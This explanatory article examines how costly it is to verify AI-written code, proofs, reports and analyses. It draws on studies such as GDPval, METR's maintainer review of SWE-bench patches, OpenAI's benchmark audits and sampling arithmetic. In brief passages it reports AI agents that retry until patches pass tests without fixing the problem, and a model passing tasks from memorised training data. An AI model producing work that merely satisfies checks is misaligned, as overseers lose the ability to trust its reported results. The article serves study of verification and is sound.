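# How the Cost of Checking AI Output Differs Between Code, Mathematics, Law, Medicine, Data Analysis and Prose

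## What checking AI output involves and why its cost varies

AI systems write computer programs, mathematical proofs, legal memoranda, summaries of medical records, data analyses and essays, usually within minutes. Before anyone relies on the result, someone has to check whether it is right, which AI researchers mostly call verification. A program can do much of this work in seconds for some outputs, while others take a careful person about as long as the task itself would have taken, and occasionally longer. This difference matters more now that producing the output takes little work. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, argues that the labour of writing a plausible scientific paper used to work as a rough filter against bad ones, and that AI has reduced that labour without reducing the labour of checking as much.

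Checking cost is the time, money and expertise it takes to find out whether an output is right. It excludes the work of correcting errors. An accountant who establishes that a total in a report is wrong has finished checking it; finding the right total and revising the paragraphs that depend on it is further work. Long tasks tend to cost more to check than short ones, so a relative measure is also useful. The checking ratio is the checking cost divided by the cost of a competent person doing the task from scratch. At a ratio of 0.1, checking takes a tenth of the effort of doing the task. At a ratio of 1, the AI's output saves nothing, even if it is flawless.

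*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark built from the work of professionals in 44 occupations, compares checking a task with doing it, in both time and money. On 220 of the tasks, the professionals estimated that the work took 404 minutes on average, while reviewing a model's version took 109. The checking ratio is therefore about 0.27 in time and about 0.24 in money ($86 against $361). Correcting has to be counted separately, because someone who tries the model once has to review the output every time and also do the whole task whenever the output is not good enough. OpenAI's GPT-5 beat the human version in 39 percent of comparisons, so the expected time was 109 minutes of review plus 61 percent of 404 minutes, or roughly 360 minutes including the model's running time. The whole job was therefore only 1.12 times faster, although the model itself worked 90 times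 faster than a person.

The figure of 0.27 probably understates how long careful checking takes compared with doing the work. The reviewers were grading finished work, which does not require tracing each statement to its source, and the 404 minutes comes from the professionals' own reports of how long such work takes them.

### The steps of a check

Checking AI output involves splitting it into claims, finding a reference, comparing each claim with the reference, and judging what the comparison shows. A claim is the smallest statement that can be true or false, or supported or unsupported, on its own. For example, an AI system might summarize a 40-page lease in one page for someone about to sign it. If the summary says "the rent rises 3 percent a year and the landlord repairs the roof", it makes two claims. The reference is whatever the output is checked against, which here is the lease and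 elsewhere might be a test suite, a patient record, a dataset or a known answer. The checker also has to judge whether a match is enough to support the claim. Clause 12 of the lease may make the landlord responsible for roof repairs while a schedule at the back makes the tenant responsible, so a match with clause 12 alone doesn't show that the summary is correct.

In a scientific paper each step is harder. The central claims may differ slightly between the abstract, the results and the conclusion. The evidence may be in an appendix or another paper, and the argument may depend on unstated assumptions. Ma attributes much of the effort to prose itself, because an author turns a network of claims and evidence into linear text, and everyone who checks the argument has to rebuild that network. AI output may never have been based on such a network.

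People easily skip the last step, the judgement, because a successful comparison feels like an answer. The mathematician John D. Cook gives two examples in *Automation and Validation* (2025). Consistency checks, such as whether a transaction's inputs equal its outputs, are necessary but not sufficient, because books that balance may still contain an error. Cook also looked into collision-avoidance software for drones that came with a mathematical proof of correctness. The proof covered objects flying at exactly constant velocity and the same altitude, and Cook notes that nobody would need the software under those conditions.

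A check can go wrong in two ways. It can accept a wrong output, which is a false pass. For example, the tenant approves "you may leave with six months' notice" because the lease mentions six months, but overlooks that the right begins only in year five. A check can also reject or flag a correct output, which is a false alarm, and somebody then spends time looking again. Making a check stricter usually reduces false passes but increases false alarms.

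An omission is something important in the source that the output leaves out. If the summary never mentions that the tenant's parents must guarantee the rent, it can badly mislead the tenant even if every claim in it is correct. Checking those claims will not reveal the omission, so someone has to read the lease. Cook describes the general difficulty in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024): one example is enough to show that a solution exists, but with a claim that none exists, "how do you know whether you've looked hard enough?"

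Measuring how often checks fail is itself difficult. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike says a good test of assisted checking needs real-world tasks that are too difficult for people to evaluate directly, but for which the experimenter has some way of knowing the right answer. These requirements are hard to meet together, and studies of checking tend to relax one slightly to meet the others.

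### Asymmetry of verification

Researchers call the gap in effort between producing an answer and checking it "asymmetry of verification". Jason Wei uses it in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) to predict which tasks AI will master. Among his examples is sudoku, which takes a long time to solve and almost no time to check. The solver tries numbers, runs into contradictions and backs up, while the checker only has to look once at each row, column and box. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) attributes the difference to search, because producing an answer means finding it in a vast space of possibilities, while checking means testing the one at hand.

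Adding two 900-digit numbers follows a fixed procedure and involves no search. The obvious way to check the sum is to repeat the procedure, so Wei counts adding and checking as about equal work. An essay can take longer to check than to write, because a writer can produce a plausible sentence in seconds without evidence, whereas a fact-checker must find a source for every statement.

The essay example compares checking with writing, and a writer may not have looked anything up. The checking ratio divides by the time a competent person would need to write the essay, including the time to find out the facts. An essay that takes an hour to write and a day to fact-check might have taken a conscientious author two days, so it can be slower to check than to write and still have a ratio below 1.

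The effort of checking an answer, relative to finding it, can vary widely even within one kind of task. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) counted the searches AI models made when answering questions using the web and when checking candidate answers. A typical question is to identify a video game from 1992 given obscure facts about the other games in its series. Finding the game means searching through many candidates, while checking a proposed game means looking up each fact. The model K2 averaged 38.2 searches to answer a question from a Chinese-language set of such puzzles and 6.3 to check an answer, a ratio of 0.16. On GAIA, a set of more varied assistant tasks, it averaged 6.2 and 5.8, a ratio of 0.94. These counts don't directly measure a person's hours, but they show that knowing a task is "web research" is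 little help in predicting how much effort a check will take.

Some checks are slow because the evidence does not exist yet. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, in Wei's example, and it would take years to learn whether it does people good. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build this delay into an economic model:

$$c_H = w(S) \cdot \frac{t}{S}$$

Here $c_H$ is the cost to verify, $t$ is the time until an outcome is known (milliseconds for a compiler error, years for a venture capital investment), $S$ is the checker's experience and $w(S)$ is the wage for that experience. An expert can foresee problems without waiting for them, which shortens the check, but also charges more. If wages rise faster with experience than speed does, the expert's check costs more despite being quicker. The formula is theoretical and comes without measured values. Its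 cost term is also broader than checking cost as defined above, because it includes the risk that the checker carries while an error goes unnoticed.

### Certificates and references made in advance

Sometimes the producer can make the checker's job easier. A certificate is extra output whose purpose is to make a check cheap. Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2013), in *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations*, explain it with the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two given numbers. Take 252 and 198, for which a program returns 18. Two divisions show that 18 is a common divisor (252 is 14 × 18, and 198 is 11 × 18). They do not show that there is no larger one. So the program also returns the numbers 4 and −5, which satisfy

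$$4 \times 252 - 5 \times 198 = 18.$$

Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must divide the left-hand side, so it must also divide 18 and cannot exceed 18. The checker can therefore rule out every larger candidate with one line of arithmetic, without knowing how the program found its answer.

The saving is bigger for harder problems. One program in LEDA, a software library, pairs up as many points in a network as possible, where each pair must be joined by a link. Describing the method and its code takes 15 pages, but the checker for its certificates fits on one. When Alkassar and colleagues tried to prove that the checker worked, they found that it never tested whether the pairs in the answer were links in the network, so it could accept a wrong answer. A rejection can mean either that the answer is wrong or that the answer is right but the certificate is faulty.

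Another way to make checking easier is to do part of the work beforehand. Wei mentions the answer key to a mathematics competition and the test cases for a programming exercise. Preparing them takes effort once, and afterwards each new answer is quick to check. This is worthwhile when many outputs can be checked against the same reference, but it helps little with a memo that one client needs once.

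### Whether checking is easier in general

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, disputes the general rule that checking is easier than producing, which many people have come to believe from examples like sudoku. The purest form of the argument uses the halting problem. It is trivial to write a program that halts, or eventually stops, because an instruction to print one word will do. Yet no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether it halts. Checking is harder here because the producer can pick an easy case, while the checker has to handle any program and may have to rule out every way it could fail. Sudoku and similar problems are misleading examples because they belong to a class called NP, which computer scientists define by the property that a proposed solution is quick to check.

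Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, applies the objection to ordinary work. When a contractor delivers a large piece of code, the client wants to know that it does the right thing and has no security holes. Wentworth thinks that stating those requirements precisely enough for a program to test them would take at least as much work as writing the code. Wentworth also expects that a close look at most household goods would reveal flaws that the buyer never noticed and would gladly have paid to avoid, but this is a guess that would take a lot of research to test.

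One reply is that clients can reject work they cannot check. A client who cannot tell whether a program halts can ask for a simpler one, or for a proof that it halts, which serves as a certificate. Faults are also often easier to confirm than to find. A security hole may take weeks to discover, but a working attack then demonstrates it in minutes. And delegation works in daily life, where reviewers, for example, read papers in far less time than it takes to write them.

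Daily life is a skewed sample, though, because people tend to hand over tasks whose results they can judge. Reviewing a paper is quick partly because nobody expects the reviewer to catch every mistake. Much of the dispute depends on what the checker has to establish. A checker can show that a lease summary is wrong by finding one error, but has to go through the whole summary to show that it contains none, and through the lease as well to show that the summary leaves out nothing important. Wentworth's objection is strongest where the person relying on an output needs to rule something out, such as a security hole, a later ruling that overturns a case, or a drug allergy missing from a summary.

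### Four features that set the cost

Four features go a long way towards explaining why the checking ratio differs between code, mathematics, law, medicine, data analysis and prose.

The first factor in how much work checking takes is whether there is a reference to compare the output against. A summary can be checked against the document it summarises, but a forecast comes with no reference, and assembling one may take more work than the comparison.

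The effort of checking also depends on whether a program can do the comparison. A program can run a thousand tests on a piece of code in seconds, but deciding whether a paragraph in a judgment supports a sentence in a brief takes a reader with legal training. Even with automated tests, someone still has to judge whether they covered what matters.

Unlike the sum of two numbers, a summary of a patient's record can also leave out something important. When omissions matter, the work of checking grows with the length of the source as well as the output, and a shorter summary takes no less work to check for omissions.

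The remaining feature is whether experts agree on what is right. In the *GDPval* study, professionals who compared the same pieces of work agreed with each other 71 percent of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues note that these graders often considered style, format and relevance as well as correctness, so some of the disagreement is probably about taste. Disagreement still makes a false pass harder to define, because an output that one expert accepts and another rejects is a false pass only in the second expert's view.

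People often use "hard to check" for two different problems. *Benchmarking Real Work*, a post about testing AI on realistic tasks, distinguishes tasks whose goal is unclear from tasks where it is hard to tell whether a clear goal has been met. Adding 900-digit numbers is tedious to check but has exactly one right answer. Two condolence letters take a minute to read, but another month of reading would not settle which is better. Money, better tools, certificates and checking only a sample of the claims all help when a check is merely laborious, but when there is no agreed answer, more checking mostly produces more opinions. *Rubric Curriculum RL* makes the corresponding point about AI systems that choose among several drafts: without an exact check, picking the highest-scoring draft raises the expected quality but does not guarantee a correct draft. Many outputs have both problems. An essay's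 dates and quotations have right answers that a patient checker can find, but its choice of emphasis does not.

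## Estimating the cost of a check and choosing how much to check

Someone who has to check an AI-written document can estimate the work in advance and then decide whether to do all of it. The same procedure works in any domain:

1. Split the output into claims.
2. For each claim, name the cheapest check that would settle it.
3. Estimate the minutes each check takes and the cost of getting access to the reference.
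4. Add a separate pass for omissions, which goes through the source instead of the output.
5. Add up the total and compare it with the cost of doing the task from scratch.

The quickest check often doesn't show whether a claim is correct. If a report cites a study for the statement that electric buses lose a third of their range in winter, a reader can confirm in seconds that the study exists, but has to read the relevant page to find out whether it supports the figure.

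Suppose a town council has an AI-written report on replacing its diesel buses with electric ones. The report makes 100 claims, and a transport analyst would need 30 hours to research and write it from scratch. All figures in this example are illustrative.

| Part of the check | Number | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the report into claims | 1 | 45 | 45 |
| Figures from the council's accounts | 30 | 1 | 30 |
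| Statements that cite published studies | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Calculations | 15 | 2 | 30 |
| Factual statements without a source | 10 | 12 | 120 |
| Judgements, such as which option is riskier | 5 | 15 | 75 |
| Pass for omissions | 1 | 120 | 120 |
| **Total** | | | **660** |

The check takes 11 hours, so the checking ratio is 0.37 in time. The check costs $810, at $60 an hour plus $150 for access to two paywalled studies. The analyst would have needed the same two studies, so doing the task would cost $1,950 and the ratio in money is 0.42. The ten statements without a source take four times as long to check as the thirty figures from the accounts. If the report gave exact page numbers and this halved the time for each cited statement, the check would take 9 hours.

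The ratio also limits how much time AI can save when every output gets a full check. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies this limit to the *GDPval* figures from the previous section. Reviewing took 27 percent as long as doing the task, so GPT-5 could make that workflow at most about 3.6 times faster, even if its output were perfect.

### How long a claim takes

The time per claim is the least certain part of such an estimate. For *MUCH* (2025), a dataset for testing error detectors, annotators labelled roughly 350 AI-written claims an hour as correct or incorrect, or one every ten seconds. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026), each annotator took about three minutes per claim. They checked AI answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media, and had to record the web page and passage behind each verdict. With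 three annotators, a claim cost about $7.50 to check. The average answer contained 11.3 claims, so checking one answer cost about $85.

Even three minutes is an underestimate, because programs had already split the answers into claims and collected up to ten web pages for each. The annotators found that these pages neither supported nor contradicted 29 percent of the claims, so a budget should include time for inconclusive checks. A checker with no figures for a similar task can time the checking of a few claims of each kind and estimate the total from those times.

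Splitting the output into claims also takes judgment, and any claim the checker misses goes unchecked. In *FactReview* (2026), a study of AI-assisted peer review, master's and PhD students with reviewing experience identified on average 68.3 percent of the claims in the papers they reviewed. The full list combined the students' claims with those an AI tool had found.

### Checking everything, the important claims or a sample

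Financial auditors face a similar choice when they examine a company's accounts. *AS 1105*, the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard on audit evidence, lets them examine every item, pick specific items, or take a sample. Examining everything suits a few large items, or a serious risk that the other methods would not address well enough. It also suits checks that a program can run on all the items, since sampling then saves very little.

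Auditors may pick specific items because they are important, unusual or prone to error. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) suggests prioritizing scientific citations that support central conclusions, quantitative findings or decisions about method. In the bus report, the price of a bus and its winter range matter more than the year the depot opened.

In the AI answers that Niwa and colleagues had labeled, only a quarter of the claims directly answered the question. Among claims that the annotators could settle, about 22 percent of both the direct answers and the supplementary claims were wrong. Checking only the direct answers would therefore have taken about a quarter of the effort and found 70 of the 250 errors. Those 70 are the errors most likely to mislead someone who asked the question, but the other 180 would have stayed in the text.

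A check of selected claims gives no reliable estimate for the rest, because the checker chose them for being unusual. The PCAOB therefore forbids auditors to project such results onto the whole population. A companion PCAOB standard, *AS 2315*, lets auditors examine every item for which they cannot accept the risk of sampling, and sample from the rest. The council could check the 15 claims on which the recommendation depends and a random 20 of the other 85. The result from the 20 would apply only to those 85.

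### What a random sample can establish

Suppose that 5 of the 100 claims in the bus report are wrong, and the checker examines 20 at random. The first wrong claim has an 80 in 100 chance of being among the 80 that nobody checks. If it is, the second has a 79 in 99 chance, and so on. The probability that the sample misses all five is

$$\frac{80}{100}\times\frac{79}{99}\times\frac{78}{98}\times\frac{77}{97}\times\frac{76}{96}\approx 0.32.$$

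The checker therefore finds at least one error about 68 percent of the time. Raising this to 95 percent takes a sample of 45.

Finding one error is much easier than finding them all. On average, a sample of 20 contains one of the five wrong claims and leaves four in the report. About one such sample in 5,000 contains all five. To have a 95 percent chance of catching all five, the checker would have to examine 99 of the 100 claims.

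A sample is useful mainly for estimating the error rate. One wrong claim in a sample of 20 suggests about five in a report of about 100 claims, but the sample is so small that the true number could plausibly be as high as 20 or so. If the estimate is too high for the report's purpose, the checker can check the remaining claims or reject the report.

A clean sample sets an upper limit on the error rate. If a fraction $p$ of all claims is wrong, the chance of drawing $n$ correct ones in a row is about $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for $p$ gives

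$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With no errors in a sample of 20 claims, the upper limit on the error rate is about 15 percent. Any higher rate would have produced at least one error in the sample more than 95 percent of the time. Lowering the limit to 1 percent takes about 300 claims with no errors. The formula assumes a very large population. For a report of 100 claims the limit is a little lower, but a sample of 20 with no errors is still compatible with 12 wrong claims among the other 80.

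Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial experienced. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30, and advises readers to ask how thoroughly the trial looked for side effects. Likewise, if someone checking text notices only half of the wrong claims in the sample, the limit doubles to about $6/n$. The PCAOB warns that an auditor can examine every item and still fail to recognise an error.

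The arithmetic also depends on every claim having the same chance of selection. Checking only the first two pages gives later claims no chance, and errors may be concentrated in a later section that relies on one bad source. Sampling claims doesn't reveal omissions either. To look for missing sales, auditors start from shipping documents and check whether the accounts include each shipment. The council's checker can likewise pick random pages from the source documents and look for anything important that the report leaves out.

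### When one error spoils the whole

A 5 percent error rate may be tolerable in a background report, since one wrong claim often leaves the others intact. But the conclusion of a proof or a chained calculation can depend on every step. If exactly one of 100 steps is wrong, a random check of 20 steps will miss it 80 percent of the time. The checker would have to examine 95 steps for a 95 percent chance of finding it.

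A wrong step can also leave the later steps looking correct. If the bus report overstates the annual mileage tenfold, it will overstate the fuel savings and make the buses seem to pay for themselves far too soon. Each later multiplication is still correct for the number it uses, so a reader can find the error only by checking the mileage itself.

Small error rates add up quickly in a long chain of steps. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, calculates that if each step is right 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, a chain of 100 steps is entirely right only 36.6 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, this falls to 0.6 percent. To keep each stretch between checks at least 80 percent reliable, a person would have to check the work every 22 steps at the 99 percent rate and every 4 steps at the 95 percent rate. The calculation assumes that any error ruins the whole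 chain, which is too pessimistic where a later step can expose or cancel an earlier mistake.

The PCAOB justifies sampling by weighing the time and cost of examining all the data against the harm of a wrong conclusion. If that comparison doesn't justify accepting some uncertainty, auditors have to examine everything.

### Models of human effort

Liang's paper also models how people divide their effort when they work with AI. It splits human effort $H$ into specifying what the AI should do, verifying the result, correcting errors and decomposing the task into manageable pieces:

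$$H = H_{\text{spec}} + H_{\text{verify}} + H_{\text{correct}} + H_{\text{decompose}}.$$

A task consists of decisions, and some share of them is novel, meaning the AI cannot infer what the person wants. Each of the four kinds of human effort grows in proportion to the number of decisions, so a task twice as long takes twice the effort. Better AI reduces the effort per decision, but total effort still grows with the task unless all four kinds disappear. Liang acknowledges that this proportionality follows directly from the assumptions. Verification effort can grow less than proportionally when a test suite or a proof assistant does the checking.

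The model's numbers come from simulations with settings that Liang chose. In one simulation, 30 percent of decisions are novel, and the settings imply that 100 decisions take about 30 units of effort to specify, 5 to check and 49 to correct. Checking takes little effort there because Liang set it at 0.05 units per decision. The simulation also assumes that the person finds and corrects every error the AI leaves. It therefore provides no evidence about how much of people's effort goes into checking. Liang also compares the model with real studies, including a trial in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools, and attributes that result to novel tasks. But Liang gives no measurement of how novel the tasks were, so the comparison is a weak test.

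*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to AI without checking it, or delegate it and check the result. A small difference in the ability to spot errors can change which option is best for the worker. A worker who rarely spots errors gains little from checking and may sensibly skip it, even when the employer bears most of the harm.

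Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with data on one clinician who made diagnoses for 38 cases with and without AI. They infer that checking the AI took about 62 percent as long as working alone and caught about 9 percent of its errors. The second figure depends on a single case, because the AI alone got 14 cases entirely right and the clinician with AI got 15. Huang and colleagues do not present the exercise as a validation of the model.

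Lijo's model addresses how long to keep looking for an error. It assumes that a draft contains at most one error that matters, with probability $q$, and that finding an error takes $\kappa$ minutes on average. The best checking time is

$$V^* = \kappa \ln\frac{q}{q^\dagger}, \qquad q^\dagger = \frac{\kappa}{c-R},$$

where $c$ is the cost of an error that gets through and $R$ is the cost of repairing one that the checker finds, both in minutes. Below the threshold $q^\dagger$, checking costs more than it saves. In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to repair and 600 to deal with if it gets through, which puts the threshold at about 0.85 percent. A draft with a 5 percent chance of error then deserves about 9 minutes of checking. Showing that a system's error rate is below the threshold would take 352 drafts, all checked and all clean, by the same reasoning as the $3/n$ rule.

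Lijo tested the model only on AI reviewers, which checked AI-written financial briefs. When 30 percent of the drafts contained a wrong figure but the instructions gave the rate as 3 percent, the reviewers let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs. When the instructions gave the true rate, they let none through. This fits the prediction that too much trust leads to less checking and more missed errors. But the reviewers nearly always checked either every figure or none, whereas the formula predicts that checking increases gradually as the error rate rises.

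Ma breaks checking a scientific paper into identifying its central claims, locating the evidence for each, recovering unstated assumptions, testing whether the evidence supports the claims, judging the methods, and tracking limitations and contradictions. Ma argues that checking validity, or whether the claims follow from the evidence and methods, is often especially laborious, whereas a reviewer can form a first impression of a paper's novelty and importance from the abstract. Ma bases this argument on how reviewing works and gives no measured times.

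Student reviewers in *FactReview*, working without AI, spent an average of 95.6 minutes in total on each paper and identified an average of 5.6 issues. The study did not time each part of the work separately, so it cannot confirm that checking validity takes the most time.

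## Checking code with tests and human review

The estimates in the previous section were based on a person making most of the comparisons. With code, a computer can make many of them by running the code and comparing the result with the expected one. The remaining checks need a person and account for most of the cost.

Programmers usually deliver work as a patch, a set of changes to existing code. On sites such as GitHub, they submit the patch as a pull request, and a project maintainer decides whether to merge it into the main code. It makes sense to start with the check that takes the least effort, since a patch that fails it needs no further checking until someone fixes it.

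### The checks in order of cost

Suppose an AI system writes this Python function for a restaurant's payment app. It should split a bill evenly, with all amounts in cents:

```python
def split_bill(total: int, people: int) -> list[int]:
    share = total // people
    return [share] * people
```

The double slash divides and drops any remainder.

Compiling code or running a type checker on it usually takes seconds. A type checker confirms that the parts of a program exchange the right kinds of data. In this case, it confirms that the function takes two whole numbers and returns a list of whole numbers, so a function that always returned a list of zeros would also pass.

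The next check is to run the project's existing tests. A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. Suppose the app has two tests for splitting bills: 900 cents among three people should give 300 each, and 1,000 cents among four should give 250 each. The function passes both, so it is right for those two inputs, and the rest of the test suite shows that the patch hasn't broken other tested behaviour. But both bills divide evenly, so the tests can't reveal an error that occurs when there is a remainder. If three people split 1,000 cents, the function charges each of them 333, and the restaurant is one cent short.

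Writing new tests takes more work, because someone has to choose inputs that would expose errors and work out the correct results. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) gives AI agents instructions for auditing their own patches. It warns that wrong patches most often survive review because the reviewer takes the expected answer from the code's output. An agent should instead derive the answer from the stated requirement before looking at the output. A tester who runs `split_bill`, sees three shares of 333 and copies them into a new test has written a test that the faulty code passes and correct code fails. The right answer is one share of 334 and two of 333. Even then, a test that requires the first person to pay the extra cent would reject a correct function that charges it to the last.

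Property-based testing avoids this problem. The tester states a property that must hold for every input, and a program checks it on thousands of generated inputs. For example, the shares must add up to the bill. With random bills and between two and ten people, `split_bill` violates this property on almost four inputs in five, so the error shows up at once. A function that charged the whole bill to one person would satisfy it, so the tester needs another property, such as that no two shares differ by more than a cent. Like any check short of a formal proof, these tests don't cover every input. By the $3/n$ rule from the previous section, 1,000 random inputs without a failure put the failure rate below about 0.3 percent, but only for the kinds of input that the generator produces. If it never tries a bill with zero people, the tests won't reveal that the function crashes on one.

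Reading the change can reveal problems that the tests don't cover. The app may already have a function that divides amounts correctly, or the restaurant may have wanted to split the bill by what each person ordered. How long the review takes depends partly on how much of the surrounding code the reader needs. Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, sorted 350 pull requests by where the evidence for the reviewers' objections lay. It was in the changed lines in 66 percent of them, elsewhere in the same file in 21 percent, and in other files in 12 percent. The true share for other files is probably higher, because the figures include only problems that reviewers noticed and wrote down, and problems that depend on distant files are easier to overlook.

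The last check is to try the software in real use. A waiter taking a payment may find that the app adds the tip after splitting the bill, so the shares no longer match the total. This kind of testing needs a realistic setting and sometimes takes weeks, since some faults appear only under heavy load or with unusual customers.

Automated systems often run the easy checks many times before a person sees anything. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes an AI agent that repairs security holes. After each edit, a program compiles the project with a memory-error detector, replays the input that caused the original crash, and runs the existing tests. If a check fails, the agent receives the error and tries again, for up to 150 turns, stopping at the first patch that passes all three checks. This saves people a lot of time, but it makes a pass less informative, because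 an agent that keeps trying until the tests pass may end up with a patch that satisfies them without solving the problem.

### What maintainers did with patches that passed

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. Each task gives an AI model a description of a real problem and the code from before it was fixed. The model writes a patch, which has to pass a set of tests that the model doesn't see. Some of these tests fail on the old code and pass once the problem is fixed. Others pass before and after the fix, and detect damage to unrelated functions.

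METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated how often projects would accept patches that pass the benchmark's tests. Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. For its main results, METR counted any patch that failed the tests as rejected.

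Maintainers don't always agree about what is good enough to merge, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers did not know which patches came from people, and accepted 68 percent of the human ones. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model with 34 percent of its patches accepted scores 50 percent.

After this adjustment, the accepted share was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automatic test score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so some of the variation between projects may come from how strict those two people were.

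METR also estimated the length of task that each model could complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a person. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when judging success by the tests and about 8 minutes when judging it by the maintainers' decisions.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not solve the problem, contained bugs or broke other code, which makes them false passes by any standard. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests were not meant to measure. Someone who needs a script to work once can ignore much of this last group, so for them the share of false passes is below half. The mix of reasons also varied by model. Claude Opus 4 had fewer patches that failed the tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and more whose only fault was poor quality. GPT-5 did substantially worse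 on quality than Anthropic's models.

METR does not present the result as a limit on what AI can do. The models had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises the patch, and METR thinks better prompting could resolve many of the remaining problems. The conditions were also somewhat artificial, since the maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches and couldn't run the project's tests, although METR told them that the patches had passed. All the models are more than a year old, and the study gives only weak evidence about how the gap changes over time. The gap seemed to widen by 9.6 points a year, but this estimate was uncertain and shrank when METR included only the models that were the best when they were released.

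Each maintainer also recorded how long the review took and how long writing a proper patch from scratch would have taken. These figures would give a checking ratio for real patches, but METR didn't publish them in its note or the appendices.

METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) estimated how long it would take to make 15 AI-written patches fit to merge. Those that passed the human-written tests needed another 26 minutes on average, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the original work had taken. This doesn't include the time needed to find out what was wrong.

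### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also reject valid code. METR had its maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the SWE-bench tests, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) suggests that the problem is more common among the hardest tasks. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each task, and another team re-checked any problems they reported. OpenAI found serious flaws in the tests or the task description in 59.4 percent of the tasks.

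In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests required the solution to be written in a particular way. One task was to make a diagram tool recognise type hints, the notes in Python code that say what kind of data a variable holds. The tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned. A patch that solved the problem but used another name failed before the tests checked what it did.

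In another 18.8 percent, the tests covered behaviour that was not in the task description. For example, one original fix dealt with three separate problems in a function for finding roots in modular arithmetic. The benchmark described only one but kept the tests for all three, so models often made the requested repair correctly and still failed.

Much of the difference between METR's and OpenAI's results comes from the questions they asked. METR checked whether the tests had rejected a valid patch among those it sampled. OpenAI checked whether the tests could reject a valid patch, and it looked only at tasks it had selected because a strong model kept failing them. The flawed tasks make up about 82 of the benchmark's 500, or 16 percent.

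OpenAI also found that the models it tested had been trained on at least some of the tasks and solutions. GPT-5.2 passed one task whose tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. A model that followed the instructions correctly but did not remember the parameter could fail the same tests.

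OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best models' scores rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after a similar audit. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests were again too strict, while others covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete patch could pass. Even careful checkers can disagree about whether a test is good enough. The engineers in the audit named low coverage as the most common problem for 9.4 percent of the benchmark, while a review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, put this at 4.1 percent.

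These audits show how much work it can take to build a reliable reference. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks to produce SWE-bench Verified, and many flaws still got through. Mistakes in a test suite can affect the verdict on any patch checked against it. Before rejecting a patch that fails, it is worth spending a few minutes checking whether the failing test requires something that the task did not.

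### When reviewers accept a pass as enough

In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries. They asked how likely respondents were to accept a change without further explanation if it had passed its automated tests. The table gives the percentage who answered "likely" or "very likely".

| Type of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
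|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2 | 73.6 |
| Documentation | 85.4 | 66.9 |
| New tests for existing behaviour | 79.5 | 61.5 |
| Restructuring that should not change behaviour | 52.3 | 19.7 |
| Performance | 23.0 | 12.1 |
| Code that does several things at once | 12.1 | 11.3 |
| Complex new features | 11.7 | 7.5 |
| Login and security | 8.4 | 5.4 |

The type of change matters more than who wrote it. Few reviewers would accept security code because it passes its tests, even from a colleague, since ordinary tests check that the right password works but cover few of the ways an attacker might get around it. The gap between human and AI authors is largest for restructuring. Restructuring is supposed to leave all of the code's behaviour unchanged, but the tests check only part of it, so the reviewer has to rely on the author for the rest. The gaps may be exaggerated, because the question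 about AI code mentioned additional human explanation and always came after the question about human code. Rahman and colleagues therefore treat them as upper bounds on the effect of authorship.

In a companion paper, *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked reviewers, apparently the same respondents, what most often convinces them that they have checked a change enough to approve it. For human-written code, 41.0 percent chose tests that cover the risky behaviour and 28.5 percent chose their own reasoning through the critical cases. For AI-written code, 23.8 percent chose tests and 55.2 percent chose their own reasoning. Several respondents distrusted tests that an AI system had written along with the code, which can be shallow or miss the same cases as the code.

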